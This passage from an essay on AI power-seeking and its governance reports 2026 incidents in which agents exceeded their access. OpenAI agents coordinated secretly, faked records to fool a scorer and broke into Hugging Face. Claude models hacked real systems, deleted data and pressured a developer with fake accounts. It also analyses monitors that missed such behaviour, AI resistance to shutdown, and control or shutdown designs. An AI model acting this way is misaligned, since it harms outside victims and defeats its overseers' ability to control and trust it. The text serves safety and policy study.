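In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

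OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test in which each had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and bring back secret data as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages in a software store they all used.

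About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the secret data without using the intended flaw, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify them. Hundreds therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. The attackers took control of some of the company's servers and copied private data.

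The agents broke into another company to defeat a check of this kind, but OpenAI had not set one up. The agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

METR used AI systems to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the labels closely.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
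| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These agents acquired power in the plain sense, mostly as a means to an end. This also looks something like instrumental convergence, because agents with many different tasks all sought the same credentials and access. But they were also all trying to satisfy the same scorer, so their goals had much more in common than Bostrom's thesis requires.

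Some of the agents had the kind of scruples that would keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this deceptive. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One noted that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

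### Agents that gave up their own chances

The agents protected their own individual positions much less than Omohundro's chess robot would. Several agreed to experiments that could crash or end their own run so that others could learn from the results. One hesitated because it still had a very large budget of computing time, but other agents urged it to go ahead. It had already seen the secret data and expected to be disqualified for that, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

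The group of agents sometimes kept knowledge and access after the members that had gained them stopped running. For example, the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with a larger budget, which went on to direct the work of many others. Measuring how much power each agent gained or lost would have missed much of this, just as a penalty on one robot doesn't cover what it achieves by building another.

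There is little evidence of how the group responded to losing access. Many agents stopped running at the same moment on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, so the attack had already faded when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. One agent that lost access decided to wait until the service recovered, and another told the message board that a credential no longer worked. Neither response looks like a fight to keep power. However, OpenAI reported that agents compromised more of its own systems over the following days, which METR's investigation did not cover.

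It is also hard to know how much the agents hid. Agents had successfully faked entries in about 7 percent of the records. The fakes METR found were small tests of ways to deceive the scorer, and it found very little reasoning about deceiving people. But METR had too much material to read without help from AI systems, and one of these had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in that model's analysis but was not confident it would have caught them.

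### Claude on the open internet

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each incident involved a single agent. The agents had been told that they had no internet access, but a partner's test environment was connected by mistake.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. During this incident it needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for money to pay for one. Omohundro's argument predicts this kind of behaviour.

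Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents largely as operational failures because the models had kept writing that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later decided it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

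Anthropic now attributes the incident to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, which favoured whatever conclusion let the model continue. The biased reasoning also led one of the company's monitoring systems to classify the model's claim that nothing was real as true, so that system would have missed the incident. A monitor that looks for an intention to gain power could likewise miss an agent whose biased reasoning has led it to conclude that it is playing a game.

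### How much depended on mistakes

Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Mistakes also contributed to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents shared a store that did not keep its users apart and found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online. In both cases, agents that held a little unintended access used it to acquire much more.

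AI agents have also overstepped when they were given internet access deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 such access during an exercise of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 percent, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. The mistakes in the other incidents explain how the agents got their opportunities, but not why they took them.

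Those opportunities were rare, so it is hard to say how often models would behave this way. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no further incidents of similar severity. This puts some limit on how much harm had gone unnoticed, but it doesn't show what the models would have done in the other runs if they had had a similar opportunity. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time.

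Even that improvement is hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice they are being tested. If they are noticing the tests, a low rate of power-seeking in a test is weak evidence of how they would behave with real power.

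### How much power did they hold?

None of these systems had nearly as much power as the arguments about catastrophe describe. They stole data, deleted records and caused people to lose time and money, but the people in charge could still cut off their access or switch them off. We therefore can't tell from these incidents whether an AI that securely controlled a country's electricity supply would leave people alone, or whether a large shift in power would lead to conflict.

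Incident records also overrepresent acquiring power relative to holding it. Investigators look into an AI agent's break-in, but not into a hospital's contract that puts an AI in charge of its medicines, even if the contract gives the AI more power over people's lives than the Hugging Face agents had. So a long list of break-ins and a short list of disasters under delegated authority don't show that only acquiring power is dangerous.

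The closest thing to an assessment of power held is METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its success in training the models to behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

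METR was therefore reassured more by the models' limited abilities than by their inclinations. Carlsmith finds systems with little power reassuring for the same reason, but this reassurance is only as reliable as the estimate of their power. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither. Its own list of limitations includes the possibility that the models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that their abilities or inclinations could change suddenly as they grow larger.

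A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published two weeks later and drew on much more private data. It considers the danger from AI that speeds up AI development. METR again agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, faster AI development would weaken that reason even if no model broke into anything again.

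## What should monitoring and capability caps measure?

METR found Anthropic's models reassuring mainly because they were not yet capable enough to do certain things. That reassurance holds only while someone keeps measuring the models, and what they should measure depends on whether the danger comes from acquiring power or from holding it.

If AI catastrophe comes mainly from acquiring power, companies and governments should watch for stolen passwords and unauthorised copies, and respond to each case by cancelling access, working out what happened and retraining the model.

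If AI catastrophe comes from the power that systems hold, regulators need to limit that power. To set the limits, they need an inventory of what each system has permission to do, how much computing power it runs on, how much people depend on it, and how quickly they could replace it.

If power shifts are the danger, regulators should take the same inventory at regular intervals and limit how much it changes each time. The limit would apply whether the system, its developers or a government caused the change.

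### Two systems

Suppose a museum uses an AI assistant to sort its email. The assistant can only read and file messages in one mailbox, but in one month it tries 40 times to give itself an administrator account and fails each time. In the same country, the health ministry has put an AI system in charge of ordering and delivering medicines for all 500 hospitals, and in ten years that system has never exceeded its instructions.

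| What an inspector measures | Museum assistant | Medicines system | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to gain power | 40 in a month | None in ten years | Museum assistant |
| Power held | One mailbox | Every hospital's medicines | Medicines system |
| Change in permissions this year | None | None | Neither |

An inspector who counts attempts would leave the medicines system alone, but its clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A system with a one-in-ten chance of a disastrous failure each year has more than a one-in-three chance of getting through ten years without any. A misaligned system might also behave well while waiting for a better opportunity.

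Inspectors should group attempts like the museum assistant's 40 by model as well as by customer. If the museum and hospital systems ran on the same underlying model, those attempts would be the best available warning about the hospitals. An inspector who ranked systems by the power they hold would put the museum assistant last and might never read its logs.

The third inspector has nothing to report, because the assistant's attempts failed and the ministry has changed no permissions. Even if an attempt had succeeded, the measured gain in power would depend on the units. Counted proportionally, an assistant that went from one mailbox to all 50 on the museum's server would have increased its power fiftyfold, while a medicines system that took on a 501st hospital would have increased its power by 0.2 percent, even though the hospital matters more.

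Besides permissions, the inventory should include how long supplies would last if the system failed and how long people would need to take over its work. Suppose the hospitals keep five days' supply of medicines, and their staff would need 20 days to start ordering by hand again. If the system failed, patients would go without for 15 days. If the last pharmacists who remember the old procedure retire, like the railway signallers, and staff then need 60 days, the gap grows to 55 days with no change in permissions. The ministry could close the original gap by storing 20 days' supply, also without changing permissions.

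Measurements of a system's acts and of the power it holds may also be connected. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models and concluded that risks such as power-seeking grow non-linearly as autonomy increases, and that models working as agents sometimes fixate on a goal and disregard people who intervene. If this holds outside tests, giving a system more freedom to act also makes it more likely to try to gain power, and limiting its autonomy would reduce both the power it holds and its attempts to gain more.

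### What incident reports cover

Two American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the Californian law, Senate Bill 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

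- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changing or removing them, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

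New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same four definitions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Three of the four definitions require that somebody has already suffered harm, although they look like rules about acts. If a model copied its own weights to a rented server abroad without hurting anyone, that would be a very clear act of acquisition, but the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived someone in the way the fourth definition describes. The museum assistant's 40 attempts would not count either. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents' faked records amounted to deceiving OpenAI and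 showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

The laws are even less suited to harm from delegated authority. They define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

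Suppose the medicines system gets the dose of a heart drug wrong by mistake and 2,000 patients die. It hasn't helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and a pharmacist who made the same mistake would not be guilty of murder. On a plain reading, the developer would have nothing to report unless the state treated the mistake as a "loss of control", which the laws leave undefined. The laws also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which could include putting an AI in charge of something vital.

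### Thresholds for ability and computing power

Both laws also require something closer to an inventory. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that defines capability thresholds, meaning ability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These duties apply before anyone comes to harm, which is an advantage over incident reports.

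The companies choose the thresholds. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause scaling if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic has since dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but that gives the company a reason to write one that is easy to comply with.

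Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Operations are easier to count than abilities are to measure, and a company can work out the number before training. However, the count is the same whether a model runs as one copy in a museum or as 10,000 copies in hospitals. It also becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. If methods became twice as efficient every year, in three years 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that would take 8 × 10²⁶ today.

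### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would replace reporting requirements with a ban. In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. Developers would also have to stop working on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

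The sponsors have already changed the threshold once. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released three weeks earlier, covered systems that merely matched human performance across a broad range of tasks.

The definition based on disempowerment comes closest to the power that matters for catastrophe, and it applies whether or not a system has ever tried to use that power. But it is hard to apply to a model on its own. A model might be able to plan a takeover but have no way to carry it out from a sealed computer. If a government connected that model to the power grid and the army, it might fall under the ban without having learned anything new.

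The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Another is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw systems now in use, because its sponsors say today's models can already automate research and hack into computers.

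Someone who thinks today's systems are too dangerous could accept that consequence. I find the choice of traits a bigger problem. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so the ability to deceive hardly distinguishes a dangerous system from a harmless one. And if the medicines system ran on older software with none of the six traits, the ban on precursors would not cover it, even though it could do far more damage than most chatbots.

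| Rule | What triggers it | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports in California and New York | Injury, major harm or dangerous deception of the developer | Harm, and one kind of act |
| Company safety frameworks | Results of the company's own tests | A model's abilities |
| Computing thresholds | 10²⁶ operations in the state laws, 10²⁵ in the bill | Resources used in training |
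| Precursor traits in the bill | Any one of six capacities | A model's abilities |

None of these triggers depends on how many hospitals a system serves, how long people could manage without it, or the speed of change, but Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The day before he did so, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A regulator worried about power shifts would want estimates like this. But a ban on self-improvement would limit only one cause of rapid change, and would not apply if human researchers achieved the same speed on their own.

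### Stopping short of general superhuman AI

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a cap on which properties AI systems can combine. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable humans. Developers could build systems with one or two of these properties, which he calls "Tool AI", but not all three. The cap would allow a program that excels at designing drugs but can do little else, or a broadly knowledgeable assistant that works under constant supervision.

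To enforce this, Aguirre wants governments to require a full account of the computing power used to train and run AI, and to set hard limits on both. The limit on running AI would prevent a system from thinking and acting much faster than people can follow. It would also help constrain the 10,000 copies, which a limit on training does not address. He would add strict liability for harm from systems that combine the three properties, so their developers would have to pay even if they were not careless.

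Aguirre's reasons cover both acquiring power and holding it. If superhuman AI exists, he writes, "we will grant power to it, or it will take it". This makes his cap less vulnerable to Thorstad's objection that few agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. If Thorstad is right, a ban on AGI gives up a lot of useful technology to prevent unlikely takeovers. But Thorstad's objection doesn't address Aguirre's other concern, that companies might absorb much of social and economic life into AI systems even if those systems always did what their owners wanted.

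The cap would still allow the medicines system, which is autonomous and better than people at its job but can't do anything else. Aguirre accepts that Tool AI would be disruptive, but thinks people could govern its risks as they do those of other powerful technologies. That is reasonable for a single tool, but less obvious for a country that has handed medicines, electricity and food to three separate tools and can no longer manage any of them without AI.

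### Limiting growth

Goldstein proposes to address power shifts by capping the growth of AI capability. Such a cap could keep the peace at any level of capability, but it sets no upper limit. Growth of 5 percent a year would still increase capability roughly 130-fold in a century. A reader who fears large amounts of AI power, however slowly they build up, needs a cap like Aguirre's, which does set an upper limit.

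A cap on the level of capability can even cause the sudden shift that Goldstein wants to avoid. Suppose a government bans all large training runs for four years, while researchers working on small models double training efficiency each year. When the ban ends, the first company to use as much computing power as a large run used before the ban will get the equivalent of a run 16 times as large. A government could avoid this by raising the limit in small steps, with tests between them.

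The weak point of capability caps is the tests used to enforce them. Abilities can jump, as Goldstein warns, so a company could respect a limit on the growth of computing power and still produce a model that was suddenly much better at, say, breaking into computers. Limiting ability directly would require a scale for measuring it, and there is no accepted way to say that one model is 10 percent more capable than another. Even with such a scale, if scores could be wrong by 15 percent either way, a company whose models improved by 20 percent in a year might appear to have kept to a 10 percent limit.

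Capability tests are more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it. A model that passes a test has the ability unless it cheated, but a model that fails may still have it, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have held back. A cap also gives the developer little reason to look hard for abilities that would make a model subject to the cap. Outside testers with full access would help, and a cautious regulator could set the limit well below the level it fears.

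### Capping what systems are in charge of

Much of this difficulty comes from treating a model's abilities as a measure of its power. A mediocre official with nuclear launch codes can do more harm than a brilliant mathematician locked in a library. Governments could therefore limit what a model controls as well as what it is able to do. For example, they could forbid any one model from serving more than a fifth of a country's hospitals, or require that people be able to take over a vital service from a model within a week.

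Inspectors can check such limits without a theory of intelligence, by counting hospitals and timing a drill. The limits would also apply to systems with spotless records, as someone who fears held power would want. But they impose a burden every year to guard against a disaster that may never come.

Suppose the medicines system makes 100 fatal errors a year, and people doing the same work would make 200. To keep staff in practice, the ministry gives them the work one day a month, which causes about three extra deaths a year. If the practice would save 10,000 lives in a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, it saves ten lives a year on average and is worth doing. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it saves only one. The ministry can't tell from ten years of good behaviour which of these chances is right, so it would have to rely on what engineers know about how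 the system might fail.

Limits on positions would also be a poor defence against a very capable system that ignored them. A regulation limiting a model to a fifth of the market would not stop one that could break into the other hospitals' computers. Limits on ability and logs of attempted break-ins matter more for such a system.

### Who enforces the cap?

A body that could stop everyone from training powerful AI would be very powerful. Aguirre points out that only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could enforce caps through the supply chain and security features built into the chips. Whoever controlled those features could presumably shut down a rival's data centre or let an ally exceed the limit. If the enforcer exempted its own systems, it would have the best AI in the world and a legal right to stop anyone else from catching up.

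The bill in Congress raises a milder version of the problem. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the new department to build or sell advanced AI. Officials would then decide who could compete, and the companies that already had charters would have a strong interest in who else got one.

Aguirre would answer that power is concentrating anyway. He expects an uncontrolled race to leave superhuman AI in the hands of a few giant companies, which might take over governments or merge with them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that there would be many equal competitors without a cap. But it doesn't show that a government enforcing the cap would be safer than the companies, and a government already has an army and a police force.

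The inventory that regulators keep for AI systems could also cover the body that enforces the limits, recording what it can switch off, whose consent it needs and how quickly a court or parliament could overrule it. Several bodies could each hold part of the key to the chips, so that none could use it alone. The limits could also apply to the government's own models, including military ones. That would remove the most dangerous exemption, but governments would probably resist this condition most.

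The last difficulty is international. According to Roll Call, Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an agreement with other countries. A cap in one country would shift power towards rivals without one, and fear of such a shift is a standard reason for preventive war. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. Inspectors would need access to foreign data centres to verify compliance, but an inspectorate that every government would accept might be too weak to stop a government that cheated.

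## When can shutting an AI down prevent catastrophe?

If inspectors find that a company has broken a cap, or that its system is more dangerous than the tests suggested, the authorities can still order the company to switch the system off. Shutdown takes power away from the AI, but people don't always get that power back. If an AI has stolen a password, engineers can cancel the password and carry on as before. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, imagines a harder case. An agent that allocates a country's energy diverts electricity to its own computers, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Halting the agent ends the diversion, but the plants need days to recover, and people have nothing to replace that water in the meantime.

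Stopping a system can even cause a disaster. In July 2013, an oil train parked above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec caught fire. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut down its locomotive, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The train later rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

### When people lose the option

Suppose the health ministry suspects that its medicines system is dangerous. If the system is dangerous, it will eventually cause 100,000 deaths unless someone stops it. The table uses invented numbers to show how the case for stopping it changes. The last column gives the probability of danger above which an attempt to stop the system would, on average, prevent more deaths than it causes. To calculate it, multiply 100,000 by the attempt's chance of success, then divide the deaths the attempt would cause by the result.

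| Stage | Deaths from trying to stop it | Chance of success | How likely the danger must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: trial in five hospitals | 1 | 100% | 0.001% |
| Year 4: all 500 hospitals, old staff still there | 100 | 99% | 0.1% |
| Year 10: old staff gone | 10,000 | 90% | 11% |
| Year 15: system able to resist | 20,000 | 10% | Not worth trying even if certain |

By year 15 the ministry has lost the option of shutting the system down, because an attempt would save 10,000 lives on average but cause 20,000 deaths. The largest change that the ministry could have prevented came between years 4 and 10, when the probability required to justify a shutdown rose about a hundredfold. The system acquired nothing in those years, but the probability rose because the pharmacists who could have replaced the system left. The ministry can reverse that loss by training new pharmacists, but it may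 never reverse the loss in year 15.

The tiny figure for year 1 compares stopping now with never stopping. The ministry can also wait, learn more and still stop easily in year 4, so the figure doesn't mean that the ministry should cancel the trial. Waiting becomes dangerous when the next step would remove the option to stop, so the ministry should think hardest about letting the old staff go.

Waiting should at least bring better evidence about honest mistakes, since ten years of records from 500 hospitals reveal more than a few months from five. But Perez, drawing on Carlsmith, warns that a more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people would detect, and may make only the ones they would miss. A fall in the number of warning signs might then mean only that people can no longer see the danger.

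### Choosing a trigger

Officials could agree in advance on what would make them stop a system.

| Stop the system when | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| It tries to acquire power | Confused systems and harmless shortcuts | Harm from power people gave it; attempts nobody detects |
| Its power reaches a set level | Reliable systems doing important work | Many weak systems acting together |
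| People are about to lose the ability to take over | Safe systems whose backup has lapsed | Harm too fast for any backup; hidden copies |

False alarms are a serious problem for the first rule because dangerous systems are probably rare. Suppose one system in a thousand is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95 percent of the dangerous ones and 2 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 systems, the monitor would flag 95 dangerous ones and 1,998 harmless ones. Switching off about 21 harmless email assistants to catch each dangerous one might be acceptable, but switching off that many harmless hospital systems would not be. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or tool access. A soft stop is a better response to a first alarm if the system can still do its essential work.

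The first rule can also miss an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of such violations, on average almost four steps early. But the monitor worked by detecting a pattern, and this kind of drift includes no single clear attempt that would trigger the rule.

Regulators can enforce a limit on an AI's level of power without having to catch it misbehaving, but the limit may be hard to defend in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", objecting that the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, though the government then issued a second order to the same effect. A company whose powerful AI had a clean record would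 surely make the same objection as the court.

The third rule fits the timeline best, because it applies before the old staff leave. Officials must not wait until nobody can take over, because stopping the system would then kill the most people. They could act as soon as a drill showed that staff needed longer to take over than supplies would last. Even then, they should usually start by halting the system's expansion and rebuilding the backup, and shut the system down only as a last resort. The rule would not help against an AI that could launch missiles in an hour.

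People often ignore triggers anyway. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 percent of those cases. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. Officials deciding whether to shut down a hospital system would have much better reasons to hesitate.

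Perez describes a railway rule that didn't depend on anyone's courage. By 1898, drivers on London's Metropolitan Railway had to stop when their wheels set off a warning charge on the track, and to treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal. A ministry could similarly let an AI's authority expire every month unless staff had passed a drill in taking over its work. But the expiry would have to begin an orderly handover, because an abrupt shutdown can be dangerous. Suddenly cutting the power to a chemical plant, for example, can cause the explosion that the shutdown was supposed to prevent.

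### Could the threat of shutdown start the fight?

An AI that wants to keep running and knows what would trigger a shutdown has a reason to act before people shut it down. Saklakov models this as a game in which the AI either cooperates or fights, while people either trust it or try to shut it down first. People do best if they trust an AI that cooperates and worst if they trust one that fights. If the AI would gain by fighting people who trusted it, they foresee this and try to shut it down. The AI expects this, so it has no reason to cooperate. Saklakov concludes that a stable peace is possible only if the AI would be worse off fighting.

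Saklakov doesn't put numbers on people's side of the game, but suppose a peaceful future is worth 100 to them and an AI takeover 0. Early on, shutting down a cooperative AI leaves them with 90, because they lose only its services, and shutting down one that fights leaves them with 50. They should strike first if they think the AI is more than about 17 percent likely to fight. Once they depend on the AI, those values might fall to 40 and 20, and they should then strike only if a fight is more than 75 percent likely. Dependence makes a human attack less likely, but only because people have to tolerate a higher risk that the AI will fight.

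Saklakov notes that an AI expecting an attack would have more reason to fight, and the earlier formulas show how much more. Suppose an AI with a discount rate of 0.99 would lose 20 steps' worth of reward in a confrontation. If people have a 0.1 percent chance of shutting it down at each step, confrontation is worthwhile only if the AI would lose less than about 8 steps' worth, so it leaves them alone. If a warning sign leads officials to raise that chance to 1 percent, the limit rises to 48.75 and the AI fights.

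In this example, the officials provoke the AI by increasing the threat to it while leaving it running. A shutdown that worked at once would give it no time to respond. This is a reason to shut an AI down quickly and quietly rather than issue a long public ultimatum, although secrecy makes it harder for anyone to challenge a mistaken order.

Saklakov also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but concedes that checking an AI's incentives may be computationally intractable. People would therefore act on suspicion and might shut down an aligned system. Saklakov warns that this too could lead to confrontation. But an aligned AI never fights in this model, so it would presumably let people switch it off, and they would lose a useful system but avoid a war.

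Mossakowski and Grass (2026) take the worry about provocation further in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*. They cite Wolfhart Totschnig's argument that trying to keep advanced AI under control is "potentially counterproductive", because even a short period in which each side could destroy the other might push them into war. Mossakowski and Grass propose gradually reducing control over an AI that is developing its own aims, and negotiating with it. Human qualities such as creativity and the ability to surprise would give the AI reasons to cooperate.

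That might appeal to an AI that valued human company. But an AI that wanted only paperclips would have little use for human creativity once it could design better factories itself. People who had given up the off-switch would then have nothing else to bargain with.

### Agents that don't mind being shut down

A threat of shutdown can't provoke an agent that doesn't care when it is shut down. One way to build such an agent would be to make it value a short run and a long run exactly equally. But even then, the chance to make one extra paperclip in the long run would give the agent a reason to resist.

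The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, however good or bad either becomes, while still having preferences between runs of the same length. In Thornley's usage, having no preference means choosing at random. For example, someone might choose randomly between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

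Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of run is. It behaves like a person who is certain they cannot change when they will die. Suppose a paperclip-making agent can either allow a shutdown or use some of its wire to block it.

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if it keeps running | Chance of early shutdown |
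|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Block shutdown | 9 | 18 | 10% |

An ordinary agent blocks shutdown because it expects 17.1 paperclips if it does and 15 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each of the two possible run lengths. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips at either length, so it won't give up paperclips to resist shutdown.

To train such an agent, Thornley proposes reducing its reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. The agent would be prevented from remembering its earlier choices, so it would have to choose at random to avoid the penalty. Thornley and colleagues found that this worked for simple agents. A common objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences could make a series of trades that left it paying for something it could have had for free, and might fill the gaps to prevent this. Thornley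 replies that the agent could avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

The guarantee is weaker if resisting shutdown uses none of the agent's resources, since the agent then has no reason not to resist. Usually, though, resisting takes at least a little time or computing power. A bigger limitation is that the proposal deals with keeping power much better than with acquiring it. If breaking into a second data centre would double the agent's output however long it ran, the agent would have a reason to break in. Engineers would then have to switch off two data centres, even though the agent wasn't trying to avoid shutdown.

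Perez describes another proposal, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, for an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak system couldn't achieve this, so it would do the useful work that people gave it as a second goal. A system strong enough to escape its containment would use that strength to switch itself off, which in effect builds a limit on power into the agent. Conitzer's guarantee depends on developers not then building anything stronger. An agent with this goal might also cause trouble until somebody switched it off.

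### Promising an AI something in return

People could instead make shutdown less of a loss for the AI. At a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, the AI in the last example fights shutdown if fighting would reduce its reward by less than 48.75. Suppose people promise to compensate the AI for being shut down by doing something for its goals worth 100 steps of reward. If the AI thinks there is a 50 percent chance they will keep the promise, it fights only if fighting would reduce its reward by less than about 24. If it fully believes the promise, it has no reason to fight.

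People could keep such a promise to an AI that wanted paperclips by making some. Persuading the AI to believe them is harder, because it couldn't complain about a broken promise once it was switched off. An independent trustee could hold the money and publish what happened to earlier systems. But people also control what the AI sees, and developers run many tests in which they tell models false things, so they may struggle to persuade a model that a real promise isn't another test.

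### Writing shutdown into a code

Microsoft AI has drafted similar requirements. Its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released as a draft in September 2026, ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

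Requiring an AI to accept shutdown concerns whether it keeps power, while requiring it to accept failing a task would discourage it from acquiring power. The second requirement fits the Hugging Face break-in well, because many of the agents involved had impossible tasks and would have done no harm if they had simply failed.

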